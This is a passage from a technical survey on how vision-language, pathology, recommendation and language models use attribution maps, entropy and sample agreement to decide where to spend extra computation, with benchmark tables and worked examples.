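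Three maps were tried in the first step. Relative attention divides each patch's attention under the question by its attention under a fixed instruction to describe the image. This reduces the effect of patches that receive a lot of attention whatever the question. For example, a patch of sky with a weight of 0.10 under both prompts has a ratio of 1, while a street sign with 0.04 under the question and 0.01 under the general instruction has a ratio of 4 and ranks higher. The second map avoids the additional run with the general instruction by multiplying each attention weight a by max(0, ∂v/∂a), where v is the log probability of the most likely first word of the answer. The third map is the edge-filtered pixel gradient.

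The second step needs a rule for comparing windows of different sizes, because larger windows tend to have higher totals. Zhang and colleagues chose the size with the largest difference between its best total and the average total at neighbouring positions. In a strip with importance values 0, 0, 5, 5, 0, 0, the best window of length 1 has a total of 5, and its neighbours average 2.5. At length 2, the best total is 10 and the neighbours average 5. At length 4, the best total is still 10, but both neighbours also total 10. The differences are 2.5, 5 and 0, so the rule picks length 2, which exactly covers the important part.

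### The right region, even with a wrong answer

The method assumes that the model can locate an object it cannot see well enough to identify. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 4,370 questions from TextVQA, a benchmark about text in photographs, after marking the region that contained each answer. They divided the relative attention inside that region by the average relative attention across all boxes of the same size, so a ratio above 1 means the model favored the correct region. In all four models, the average ratio was well above 1 in most layers, and it was about as high when the model answered incorrectly as when it answered correctly.

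This supports using attention to choose where to zoom, but it also means the ratio can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. A system that zooms only on some questions needs a separate gate. Zhang and colleagues applied the crop to every question.

They also cropped the images to the marked regions, which gives an approximate upper limit on the accuracy of any method that chooses one crop. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 39.4% to 70.0% when the text covered less than 0.5% of the image, but only from 50.7% to 57.0% when it covered at least 5%. The model could therefore read much of the small text once it was enlarged.

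### Gains by benchmark and added time

The table gives LLaVA-1.5's accuracy, in percent, with the two attention maps. V* Bench contains questions about small objects in crowded photographs, DocVQA about scanned documents, and POPE about whether an object is present. The last three benchmarks in the table mostly concern larger objects.

| Benchmark | Average image size | No crop | Relative attention | Gradient-weighted attention |
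|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench | 2246 × 1582 | 42.4 | 62.3 | 57.1 |
| TextVQA | 954 × 818 | 47.8 | 55.2 | 56.1 |
| DocVQA | 1776 × 2084 | 16.0 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| POPE | 584 × 478 | 85.3 | 87.3 | 87.0 |
| A-OKVQA | 581 × 480 | 59.0 | 60.7 | 59.9 |
| GQA | 578 × 482 | 60.5 | 61.0 | 61.0 |
| VQAv2 | 577 × 485 | 75.6 | 76.5 | 76.1 |

The gains were largest where shrinking the image removed the most detail. The pixel gradient did worse than either attention map on V* Bench (46.1%) and TextVQA (51.7%). V* Bench has only 191 questions, so the five-point difference between the attention maps there amounts to ten questions.

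Crops chosen using attention raised accuracy on TextVQA by 7 to 8 points. The marked crops raised it by about 17 points, averaged over the three sizes of text, so attention achieved a little under half of the improvement that a perfect choice of location would give. Zhang and colleagues used a small labelled sample to decide which layer's attention to use, but averaging all layers, which needs no labels, worked about as well for LLaVA-1.5 on TextVQA.

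On a graphics processor, finding the crop added 1.16 seconds with relative attention, 0.89 with gradient-weighted attention and 2.36 with the pixel gradient. LLaVA-1.5 took 0.17 seconds to generate each word or word fragment of its answer. The added time does not depend on the answer's length, so it matters little for long answers. Most answers on these benchmarks are a word or a short phrase, however, and the added time could exceed the time taken to generate them.

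Newer models that accept larger images gained less. On V* Bench, relative attention raised LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy from 58.1% to 61.8%. The single crop also helped less with counting and with relations between objects, which can require looking at several regions at once.

### When the first pass misses the object

An attribution map can help locate an object only if the model picked up some information about it in the first pass. When LLaVA-1.5 shrinks an average V* Bench photograph to 336 pixels across, an object 100 pixels wide becomes 15 pixels wide, about the width of one patch. Zhang and colleagues therefore divided these photographs into blocks smaller than 1024 × 1024 pixels, computed a map for each block, and joined the maps before choosing a crop. Without the blocks, accuracy with relative attention was 47.6% instead of 62.3%, so most of the method's gain on this benchmark depended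 on computing the maps at higher resolution. An average photograph is divided into about six blocks and so requires about six maps.

Computing the maps block by block did not help every model. With InstructBLIP, another multimodal model, it lowered the accuracy of gradient-weighted attention from 42.4% to 37.7%, possibly because the map for a block without the object still has a highest point, which competes with the right region after the maps are joined.

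The effect of a badly chosen crop also depends on whether the system keeps the original image. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the model still has the whole image when it answers a second time. If a system answers from the crop alone, a bad crop removes information that the first answer used, and a right answer can become wrong.

### Checking candidate regions before answering

A second method uses a map only to propose regions, which it then checks. *FOCUS* (Zhong, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) first has the model extract the object's name from the question, for example "red car". It then compares the name's tokens with the image patches, using vectors the model already stores while generating text. For each token, a separate map shows its cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point in the same direction) to each patch. Multiplying the maps keeps only the patches that match every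 token, so a red house scores low because it does not match "car".

FOCUS places candidate regions around the highest points of the combined map, then asks the model whether the object is in each of the best few. The model answers the actual question using the region that got the most confident "yes". Strictly, the map measures similarity, not influence on the output. But it works with fast implementations of attention, which keep the vectors it compares but don't store the attention weights that Zhang and colleagues' best methods require.

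On V* Bench, FOCUS raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 47.6% to 72.8%. It needed both the map and the check on the regions the map ranked. Using the highest-ranked region without checking it gave only 51.3%, so that region was often the wrong one.

FOCUS has the same difficulty with very small objects. On photographs about 7,400 pixels wide, each cell of LLaVA-1.5's 24 × 24 map covers an area about 300 pixels wide. FOCUS reached 45% accuracy on these photographs, compared with 49% for ZoomEye, a much slower method that searches the image region by region. With LLaVA-OneVision, a newer model, FOCUS lowered accuracy on some tasks, from 52.0% to 46.7% on satellite and aerial images and from 65.0% to 58.0% on perceiving details in diagrams and tables.

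### Trying every crop and keeping the most certain answer

A system can try enlarging each part of an image and measure the effect, rather than predict where detail is missing. *Training-free Uncertainty Guidance for Complex Visual Tasks with MLLMs* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) slides a window over the image, with a width one-sixth of the image's shorter side. At each position, it gives the model the original image, the enlarged crop and the question, and computes the average entropy of the model's output. It uses the crop with the lowest entropy, where the model is most certain, for the final answer.

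The table compares accuracy on V* Bench, in percent. It omits Zhang and colleagues' result for LLaVA-1.5 because they measured a lower accuracy for that model without cropping than Zhong and colleagues did. The accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL with the attention crop comes from Xiao and colleagues' own comparison.

| Model | No crop | Attention crop | FOCUS | Lowest-entropy crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 47.6 | – | 72.8 | – |
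| LLaVA-OneVision | 74.5 | – | 92.2 | 86.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.9 | 69.6 | – | 81.7 |
| InternVL2.5 | 71.7 | – | – | 91.1 |

The lowest-entropy crop, the one about which the model was most certain, contained the object in 79.6% of cases, so certainty is a good guide to the right region. When the model instead rated its own confidence from 0 to 10, the highest-rated crop never contained the object, probably because the model gave high ratings to almost every crop.

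A single small crop suits questions about one object better than questions about two. With the crop, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy rose from 79.1% to 94.8% on questions about objects' attributes, such as color, but only from 67.1% to 75.0% on questions about spatial relations. When the two objects were far apart, the crop could contain only one of them.

The search is slow because it tries the extra computation on every candidate. With half-overlapping windows, an average V* Bench photograph has about 176 crops. InternVL2.5 answered 1.96 questions per second without the search and 0.06 with it. Scoring the crops with a model half the size was only 1.3 times as fast and lowered accuracy from 91.1% to 89.0%. FOCUS did better on LLaVA-OneVision while checking only a few regions, which suggests that a map is most useful for reducing the number of candidates to test.

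### Choosing patches on a pathology slide

Region selection suits pathology because a digital slide can contain billions of pixels. Most systems divide the slide into thousands of highly magnified patches, run a large network on each, and combine the results. Preparing the patches and running the network take most of the time, although many patches contribute little to the diagnosis.

PathCTM, which Ge, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking in Scales*, developed, starts at low magnification. It processes the patches in several steps and computes a confidence after each one:

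C = 1 − H(ŷ)/log N,

where H(ŷ) is the entropy of the predicted diagnosis and N is the number of possible diagnoses. If C reaches 0.9, PathCTM stops. Otherwise it takes the attention map from its most confident step, selects the ten patches with the highest weights, and loads those areas at the next magnification. It combines the new evidence with its earlier summary of the slide, so it keeps the wider view. In this design, confidence decides whether to continue and attention decides where.

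When classifying breast tissue into three groups, PathCTM processed an average of 183 patches in 5.3 seconds and reached an AUROC of 0.931. CLAM, a standard method, used the same network to process 2,606 patches in 74 seconds and reached 0.920. The difference in AUROC is smaller than the variation between runs, but PathCTM was about 14 times faster. When predicting a gene mutation, PathCTM went to the highest magnification for most slides because the relevant signs are in individual cells.

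In an ablation, PathCTM without selection processed 3,529 patches, with an AUROC of 0.937 and an accuracy of 78.3%. Adding selection reduced the number of patches to 246, the AUROC to 0.931 and the accuracy to 76.3%. Carrying the low-magnification summary forward restored the accuracy.

Ge and colleagues justify the attention weights with a proposition that, under certain conditions, the weights approximate each patch's influence on the decision loss at the current magnification. A patch that looks ordinary at that magnification but contains a few abnormal cells would therefore get a low weight, and PathCTM would never magnify it.

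### Attribution as a weight in click prediction

Attribution can also help decide how much extra computation a whole input gets. *Selective Test-Time Compute Scaling for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a system that estimates whether a shopper will click on an item, based on features such as the user's profile and the item's category. A feature value that was rare in training usually has a poorly learned representation, but that matters only if the prediction depends on the value.

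The system measures each feature's influence, g_i, as the size of the gradient of the output logit with respect to the feature's representation. It also counts how often the value appeared in training and scales this to a number s_i between 0 and 1. The frequency score is the average weighted by influence,

S_freq = Σ g_i s_i / Σ g_i.

Suppose a common city has frequency s = 1 and weight g = 0.1, and a rare item has s = 0.1 and g = 0.9. The plain average frequency is 0.55, but the weighted average is 0.19 because the prediction relies mostly on the rare item.

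A second score, S_model, is larger when the logit is further from zero. The uncertainty u and the number of extra passes K are

u = 1 − [0.05 S_model + 0.95 S_freq]

K = ⌊8u⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. If S_model is 0.5, the example gets six extra passes, compared with three if the frequencies had equal weight. Each pass uses a random subset of the features, with a preference for common and influential ones, and the system combines the predictions. Every input also gets a second pass without its least reliable features.

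On data from a shopping platform, the system raised the AUROC for predicting clicks from 0.7933 to 0.7979. The gain was 0.0088 for the most uncertain inputs and 0.0013 for the least uncertain. However, the uncertain inputs also received more passes, so these figures do not show that uncertain inputs would gain more than others from the same number of passes. In a seven-day test on live traffic, the click rate was 5.3% higher than with the platform's existing model.

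The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.91 between u and the squared error, compared with 0.76 for a version without the frequency score. This is weaker evidence than it appears because only 2.5% of the examples were clicks. For the others, the squared error is the square of the predicted click probability, so the correlation mostly measures whether u is higher for items with a higher predicted probability. The researchers also did not test the influence weighting in S_freq separately, so its contribution is unknown.

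The average input needed 2.8 model calls. This counts the first prediction and its gradient calculation as one call, although the gradient adds 50% to 100% of the computation of a forward pass.

### Do the maps reflect the model?

A map can look convincing without depending on what the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed two tests for this. One replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, and the other trains a network on randomly shuffled labels. In both tests, a map that reflects what the network learned should change. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but some other methods, including guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same maps as before. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

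The result matters for methods that add an edge filter to a gradient, because the filtered map would outline objects even if the network were random. Passing the tests is a minimum requirement, since it shows only that a map depends on the model and not that it finds missing detail.

Later work measures faithfulness by changing the image. The insertion test reveals regions in order of importance and averages the predicted class's probability after each one. If the probabilities for four regions are 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the score is 0.8. A poor order might give 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, for a score of about 0.33. The deletion test removes regions in the same order, and a lower score is better.

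Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, applied these tests to a bird species classifier. For one attribution method, the insertion score was 0.68 on familiar photographs, 0.37 on a related bird collection and 0.14 on distorted versions of the familiar photographs. They conclude that the maps become less reliable under distribution shift.

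Part of this drop may come from the classifier instead of the maps. If the classifier is half as confident on unfamiliar images, every probability in the example above halves and the insertion score falls from 0.8 to 0.4, even though the order is the same. The deletion scores also fell, from 0.065 to 0.034 and 0.025, which by itself would count as an improvement. Lower confidence would explain both changes. Dividing each score by the probability for the complete image would give a fairer comparison.

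A method can also improve on one test while getting worse on the other. Gupta and colleagues added a measure of uncertainty to the selection of regions, which improved insertion scores on both familiar and shifted images. In an object-detection task, this change raised the insertion score from 0.288 to 0.306 but worsened the deletion score from 0.059 to 0.094. Both tests track the predicted class, so a map for a wrong answer can score well by highlighting the regions that support the mistake.

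### Random and central crops

Adding any close-up gives the model more pixels, so the clearest test of a map is to compare its crops with crops chosen without it. Zhong and colleagues replaced FOCUS's map with a random one but kept the checking step and the limit of eight regions. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on V* Bench fell from 72.8% to 48.7%, about one point above its accuracy without cropping. The proposed regions covered the object well in 77% of cases with the real map and 18% with the random one.

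Xiao and colleagues compared their search with random crops at matching numbers of model runs, and the search gave better accuracy for the time it took. One random version took a majority vote over the answers, and another kept the answer with the lowest entropy. The second version uses the same signal as the full search, so comparing the two mainly tests whether covering the image systematically is better than sampling at random.

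In the click-prediction study, sampling features uniformly instead of by influence and frequency lowered accuracy. That comparison tested how to choose the features each pass keeps, not which inputs should receive more passes. Ge and colleagues' main comparisons do not include randomly selected patches, so attention's contribution to PathCTM's accuracy is uncertain.

Zhang and colleagues compared their maps with other ways of choosing a crop, but not with random or central crops. One alternative narrowed the view step by step using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. It took about as long as relative attention but scored 48.6% on TextVQA, while relative attention scored 55.2%.

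A central crop would be a stronger test on TextVQA than on V* Bench. Zhang and colleagues' largest window for LLaVA-1.5 was 672 pixels wide, which covers 58% of an average TextVQA photograph but only 13% of an average V* Bench one. Enlarging the middle of the picture could therefore account for part of the gain on TextVQA, but would miss most small objects in V* Bench.

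## How do language models use their own uncertainty to allocate computation?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. A system can use these probabilities to decide whether to spend more computation on a single token. It can also combine them over a whole answer to decide whether a larger model should answer instead. If the system samples several answers to the same question, it can use their agreement to decide whether to sample more.

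### The entropy of one token

Token entropy is the entropy formula from ensembles, applied to the model's vocabulary. Researchers usually take the natural logarithm here, which gives a result in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Suppose a model has to continue "The capital of Australia is" and gives probabilities of 0.5 to Canberra, 0.25 to Sydney, and 0.125 each to Melbourne and Perth. The entropy is

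H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.25 ln 0.25 + 2 × 0.125 ln 0.125) ≈ 1.21 nats.

With 0.97 on Canberra and 0.01 on each of the others, it would be 0.17 nats.

Entropy can be high even when the model is unlikely to make a mistake. At the start of a sentence, for example, several words may be equally good, and the choice may not affect the answer. Other uncertain tokens do matter, because the reasoning can change direction after them. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes these as "forking tokens" and gives "however" and "alternatively" as examples.

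### Repeating layers at uncertain tokens

Bhattacharjee, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Gated Latent Recursion*, used token entropy as a gate inside the model. They set the gate's threshold without labels, by running the model normally on each benchmark and recording the entropy of every token. The threshold was the 95th percentile of these values, capped at 2.5 nats, so about 5% of tokens triggered extra computation. Because they set the threshold separately for each benchmark, an easy benchmark gets extra computation on about the same share of tokens as a hard one.

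A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers. When the entropy is above the threshold, the method runs the top L layers again. Their new input is 80% their original input and 20% the final layer's output, rescaled to the same size. The method repeats this up to three times, stopping early if the probabilities hardly change, and then picks the most probable token.

If a share ρ of tokens triggers up to K repeats, the arithmetic grows by a factor of at most

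1 + ρKL/N.

For ρ = 0.05, K = 3, L = 10 and N = 36, that is about 1.04. Measured running time grew more, by 13% with one repeated layer and 26% with four, because the implementation could not batch the repeats.

The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, for a model with 3 billion parameters.

| Method | Runs per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No repeated layers | 1 | 64.6% |
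| Best single choice of L | 1 | 65.0% |
| L = 10 | 1 | 61.6% |
| Vote over L = 1 to 10 | 10 | 69.2% |
| Vote over ordinary random samples | 10 | 72.6% |
| Vote over samples that vary both | 10 | 74.2% |

Repeating layers at uncertain tokens had almost no effect in a single run. The best value of L, which the researchers picked using the test answers, raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, or two questions. Accuracy fell at L = 10. The improvement came from voting over ten runs, and ordinary random sampling did better than varying L. Combining the two did slightly better than random sampling alone, by about eight questions.

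Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not vary the percentile, and their main experiments do not include repeating layers at randomly chosen tokens, so it is unclear whether entropy picked the tokens where repetition helps most.

### Confidence over a whole answer

To decide whether to pass a question to a larger model, a system needs one number for the whole answer. The model's probability for an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

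s_sum = Σ log p_t.

Every term is zero or negative, so an extra token never raises the sum. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens T gives the average, s_avg = s_sum/T. The table compares three answers.

| Answer | Token probabilities | Sum | Average | Lowest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 at 0.80 | −0.67 | −0.22 | 0.80 |
| Long | 20 at 0.95 | −1.03 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Long, with one doubtful name | 19 at 0.99, 1 at 0.10 | −2.49 | −0.12 | 0.10 |

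The sum ranks the second answer as less certain than the first, although each of its tokens is more certain. The average corrects this, but it also ranks the third answer as more certain than the first, because it averages the doubtful name with 19 easy tokens. If the question asks for that name, the third answer is probably wrong.

In *Language Model Cascades*, Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) found both biases in FLAN-T5, an older model family. In French-to-English translation, using the sum made long outputs more likely to be escalated, while using the average made short ones more likely to be. Length was still somewhat informative, because the longest translations were often repetitive. An oracle that compared the quality of the small and large models' translations also escalated longer outputs more often, but this tendency was weaker than with the sum.

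They also tried quantiles of the token probabilities. The lowest probability in an output was useful for detecting repetitions and unknown characters, while the 80th percentile was useful for detecting short, uncertain outputs. No quantile worked well on every task, so they trained a small network to combine several quantiles with the sum and the average. On question answering and classification, they trained it to output 1 if only the large model was right and 0 otherwise, so it learned to predict where escalation would help.

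The figures below compare each method with random escalation, using quality averaged over all escalation rates. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the sum was 13% worse than random, the average was 4% better, and the trained network was 15% better. On questions in Swahili, the sum was 10% better, the average was 5% worse, and the network was 5% better. A developer who picks a formula without testing it on the task can therefore end up with a gate that does worse than random escalation.

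### Produced values and abstentions

Confidence can also mean different things for different kinds of output from the same model. *Improving Cascade Routing for Structured Attribute Generation with Heterogeneous Confidence* (Mansoori, Scarinci and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that fills in product attributes, such as color or weight, for an online store. The model either outputs a value or abstains to indicate that the product information does not support one. An abstention counts as an answer, so it can be wrong, just as a value can.

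In a test of a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model on about 408,000 examples, average log-probability detected wrong values with an AUROC of 0.743 and wrong abstentions with an AUROC of 0.715. The difference is small, but 47% of wrong abstentions fell in the top confidence range, as did 75% of correct abstentions. The model's abstentions were also right 88% of the time, so there were few errors among them to catch.

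The type of attribute made a larger difference. The AUROC for detecting wrong values was 0.86 for numbers but 0.72 for text. Confidence levels also differed by type, so a single threshold escalated 14.5% of the yes-or-no values and 48.3% of the text values. The best policy set a separate threshold for each type of attribute and never escalated abstentions.

| Policy | Escalated | Precision of values | Recall of values | Relative price |
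|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 0% | 79.1% | 90.2% | 1.0 |
| One threshold for all outputs | 28.4% | 81.2% | 84.8% | 6.3 |
| Threshold per attribute type, abstentions kept | 19.3% | 81.5% | 86.2% | 4.6 |
| Large model only | 100% | 75.5% | 67.7% | 19.8 |

The separate thresholds did slightly better than the single one and needed a third fewer escalations. But compared with the small model alone, the cascade gained 2.4 points of precision (the share of produced values that are right) and lost 4 points of recall (the share of true values that the system finds). The F1 score for values, which combines the two, fell from 0.843 to 0.838. The large model was worse at this task than the fine-tuned small one, so escalating a doubtful value often didn't improve it, even when the error signal was good. The cascade did find more of the cases where abstaining was right.

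### Stopping when samples agree

Self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues introduced, is a majority vote over several sampled chains of reasoning. A system can save computation by sampling one chain at a time and stopping when the leading answer is unlikely to change. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023) introduced a widely used rule of this kind, which *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes as follows. Let v₁ and v₂ be the vote counts of the two most common answers, and let θ be the leader's true share of the votes between them. If every value of θ is equally likely at the start, then after the votes

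θ ~ Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1),

and the system stops when the probability that θ exceeds 0.5 passes a threshold.

| Votes for the two leading answers | Probability that the leader stays ahead |
|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | 0.938 |
| 4 to 0 | 0.969 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.891 |
| 5 to 1 | 0.938 |
| 6 to 1 | 0.965 |

With a confidence threshold of 0.95, the system stops after four identical answers. If one of the first few differs and the rest agree, it stops after seven answers in total. Easy questions therefore use few samples, and the saved computation can go to questions where the answers vary.

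The probability in the table concerns which answer the model gives most often, and that answer may be wrong. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) describes newer rules with statistical guarantees, but they guarantee only that the system has found the model's most common answer, not that it is correct. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) points out that these rules also reduce the number of chains but not their length, since each chain has to finish before it can vote.

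### Asking one chain several times

Some systems try to shorten a single chain of reasoning by regularly interrupting it to ask for the current answer, and stopping when several answers in a row agree. Unlike the answers compared in self-consistency, these answers are not independent, because they come from the same line of reasoning.

*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) tested 3,520 versions of this rule on recorded chains from two models. None met any of the paper's three standards for accuracy and savings. In one test on MATH-500, the first answer to appear three times in a row was right only 50.5% of the time, while the same chains were right 90.7% of the time when they ran to the end.

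The model often had not settled on an answer and gave a placeholder because the system asked for one. In the first tenth of a reasoning chain, rewording the request changed the answer 54% of the time. Stopping only after 12 consecutive answers agreed still saved 32% of the tokens, but 216 of the stops returned an answer that the model would have changed if it had kept reasoning. Continuing would have corrected a wrong answer in 155 of those cases and lost a right one in only 16.

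A rule called DEER instead waits for a natural break in the reasoning and measures the model's confidence in a trial answer. At a saving of 28%, DEER lowered accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, while the best agreement rule lowered it by 6 points. The model's uncertainty was therefore still useful for stopping early, but repeated agreement within one chain measured it poorly.

### Sharing a budget across questions

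Stopping rules determine when one question has had enough samples. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (Zuo and Zhu, 2025) treats a set of questions as a bandit problem, in which a gambler has to learn which slot machines pay out while already spending money on them. Each question is a machine, and each generated response is a play.

The basic method generates a response to every open question in each round. It closes a question once a response scores above a threshold and continues with the rest until the budget runs out. If a single response to a question is right with probability Δ, the question needs about 1/Δ responses on average. Three questions with Δ of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.05 would therefore need about 2 + 4 + 20 = 26 responses in total. Giving each of them the 20 responses that the hardest one needs would take 60. Zuo and Zhu prove a general version of this advantage, assuming that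 the score always separates right responses from wrong ones.

The basic method never finishes with an unsolvable question, so it keeps sampling answers until it reaches a per-question limit. Zuo and Zhu therefore added a rule that favors questions with varied answers and few samples so far. They tested it on MATH-500 problems that a 1-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in 16 attempts. They called a problem unsolvable if 500 attempts also failed. The rule gave more samples to the solvable problems. On the unsolvable ones, the model often produced incomplete or badly formatted responses, which lowered the measured entropy.

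That pattern may not hold for stronger models. If a model gives a different, well-formed wrong answer each time, its answers have high entropy, so the rule would keep sampling. The experiment also used the correct answers to stop sampling problems once they were solved, so only the choice among the remaining problems was label-free.

The next table shows what made the system stop spending computation on a question in each of the main experiments. Coverage is the share of questions with at least one correct response. It can be higher than accuracy because the system may return a wrong response even when it has also generated a correct one.

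| Benchmark and model | What closed a question | Average responses per question | Gain over equal allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B | Score from a reward model | 16 | 2.5 points of accuracy |
| MATH-500, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | Score from a second language model | 1 to 4 | Up to 3.4 points of accuracy |
| AIME25, Qwen3-4B | Agreement among responses | 8 | 3.3 points of accuracy |
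| LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | The correct answer | 8 | 10.0 points of coverage |

Only the AIME25 result depends on the model's own uncertainty. AIME25 has 30 competition problems, so a gain of 3.3 points is one more problem solved, averaged over four runs. The MATH-500 results depend on a reward model (a network trained to score solutions) or on a newer Gemini model acting as a judge. The budget counts the responses but not the work of scoring them, although equal allocation needs the same number of scores. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming questions, the system could stop working on a question as soon as a response was correct. In practice, this works only if the system can check responses itself, for example by running code.

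A 2026 follow-up, *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations*, also uses the correct answers to decide when to stop working on a question. It then adds solved questions to the prompts for similar unsolved ones, so its gains depend even more on a reliable way to check answers.

Liang and Kawaguchi (2026), in *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning*, combined a verifier, which scores candidate answers, with agreement among the candidates. Their controller can return the highest-scoring answer, return the majority answer, or generate more candidates. They trained small predictors on examples with known answers to make these decisions. On MATH and AIME25, the controller used 30% less computation than generating the best fixed number of candidates and was about equally accurate. The verifier was not clearly better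 than agreement at choosing the final answer. With 48 candidates, the highest-scoring answer was right on 81.0% of MATH problems, compared with 82.4% for the majority answer.

### Samples that agree on a wrong answer

Agreement is useful only if a model's wrong answers vary more than its right ones. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this with 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models (April 2025). Students in a graduate course collected 50 samples per question, using questions from GPQA Diamond (four-option science questions) and AIME. The rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer was positive in every test, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. The table shows results on GPQA Diamond.

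| Model | Majority answer wrong, all questions | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Majority answer wrong, those questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step-by-step reasoning | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

For the largest model, selecting answers with high agreement reduced the error rate only from 52% to 48%. A gate that kept these answers would escalate few questions, and nearly half of the answers it kept would be wrong. The students wrote their own prompts, which may have lowered accuracy, but Ding found the same excess of agreement in a smaller test with a fixed prompt. Shuffling the answer options also showed that some of the agreement came from an option's position rather than its content.

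A small check found similar overconfidence in three newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The smaller GPT and Claude models also chose the same wrong options more often than chance would explain, so sampling from two companies' models does not make their errors fully independent.

Tan and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which 15 samples all give the same wrong answer. They used semantic entropy, which is the entropy of the responses after grouping them by meaning. If eight of ten responses mean "Canberra" and two mean "Sydney", the semantic entropy is 0.72 bits. It detected errors with an AUROC of 0.88 when the samples disagreed, but only 0.46 when they all agreed. The second figure is low almost by definition, because unanimous errors have an entropy near zero and no right answer can have much less. How much this matters for a gate depends on how common unanimous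 errors are, and Tan and colleagues found that they become no less common as models grow.

Further sampling can also make answers worse when the most common answer is wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on GPQA Diamond and found that a majority vote was less likely to be right than a single sample on more than half of the questions. The study's entropy gate failed to identify these questions, apparently because it averaged entropy over the whole response, which diluted the uncertainty about the answer. The probability margin at the answer token gave some indication of which answers were right.

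### The effect of reasoning training

Developers now train many models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This training raises the probability of correct responses. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B this way and tested it on competition mathematics. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its confidence values became less spread out. Accuracy improved, but confidence exceeded it by more than before, with the gap growing from 0.312 to 0.362. A rule that escalates answers with confidence below 0.9 would escalate many answers before the training but very few after it.

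The reward gives the model no reason to keep using several approaches or to stay uncertain, so training can remove that variety. Ma and colleagues make the stronger claim that the reward itself causes this loss because its optimum puts all probability on a single right response, but any mixture of right responses earns the same reward. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* describes the same loss at forking tokens, where training suppresses the less likely continuations, so repeated samples become variations on the same reasoning.

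Training a model to state better confidence values does not necessarily help a gate. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), standard training of this kind lowered the calibration error but also the AUROC. This did not happen when the model had first learned to use a wider range of values. *RL-ARC* (2026) reports that earlier methods also still give high confidence to wrong answers on unfamiliar benchmarks.

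These studies compare models before and after training, which changes many things at once. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of writing out the reasoning by switching it on and off in the same trained Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. The measure was the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. If a wrong answer a appears n_a times among n wrong samples, this is

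C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

If four of six wrong samples give the answer 12 and the other two give 15 and 20, C is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.4. Reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 with the smaller model. The increase remained when Althoubi compared only questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes.

Reasoning reduced the number of errors. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. The remaining errors were harder to detect by agreement between samples, but there were fewer of them, so voting was no less useful overall. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight recovered about a quarter of the possible improvement both with and without reasoning.

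Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, using token probabilities, on eight models and five benchmarks, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote. In the 8-billion-parameter model, answers with higher log-probabilities were more likely to be correct with reasoning off but less likely to be correct with reasoning on. A gate tuned in one mode could therefore give extra computation to the wrong questions in the other, and a developer would need labelled examples from both modes to notice.

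## How do the signals compare with each other, with random choice and with an oracle?

Most of the studies described so far tested one kind of signal on their own data, so their figures are hard to compare. Four other studies ran several signals on the same inputs and compared them with random choice, and three also calculated what an oracle would achieve. The signals worked well in simulated physics and much less well in driving, language understanding and choosing between a chatbot's answers.

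### Step-doubling

Lakshmanan and Chopra (2026), in *Hybrid Neural World Models*, trained surrogates that jump straight to a later state of a physical system. The network f takes the current state s and a time span T, and predicts the state after T in a single pass. They trained it on spans of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 time steps, so for every span above 1 it has also learned half that span. This makes a check called step-doubling possible. The system predicts the state after T directly, then predicts it again in two passes of T/2, using the first result as the input to the second. The signal is the distance between the two predictions:

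ê(s, T) = ‖f(s, T) − f(f(s, T/2), T/2)‖.

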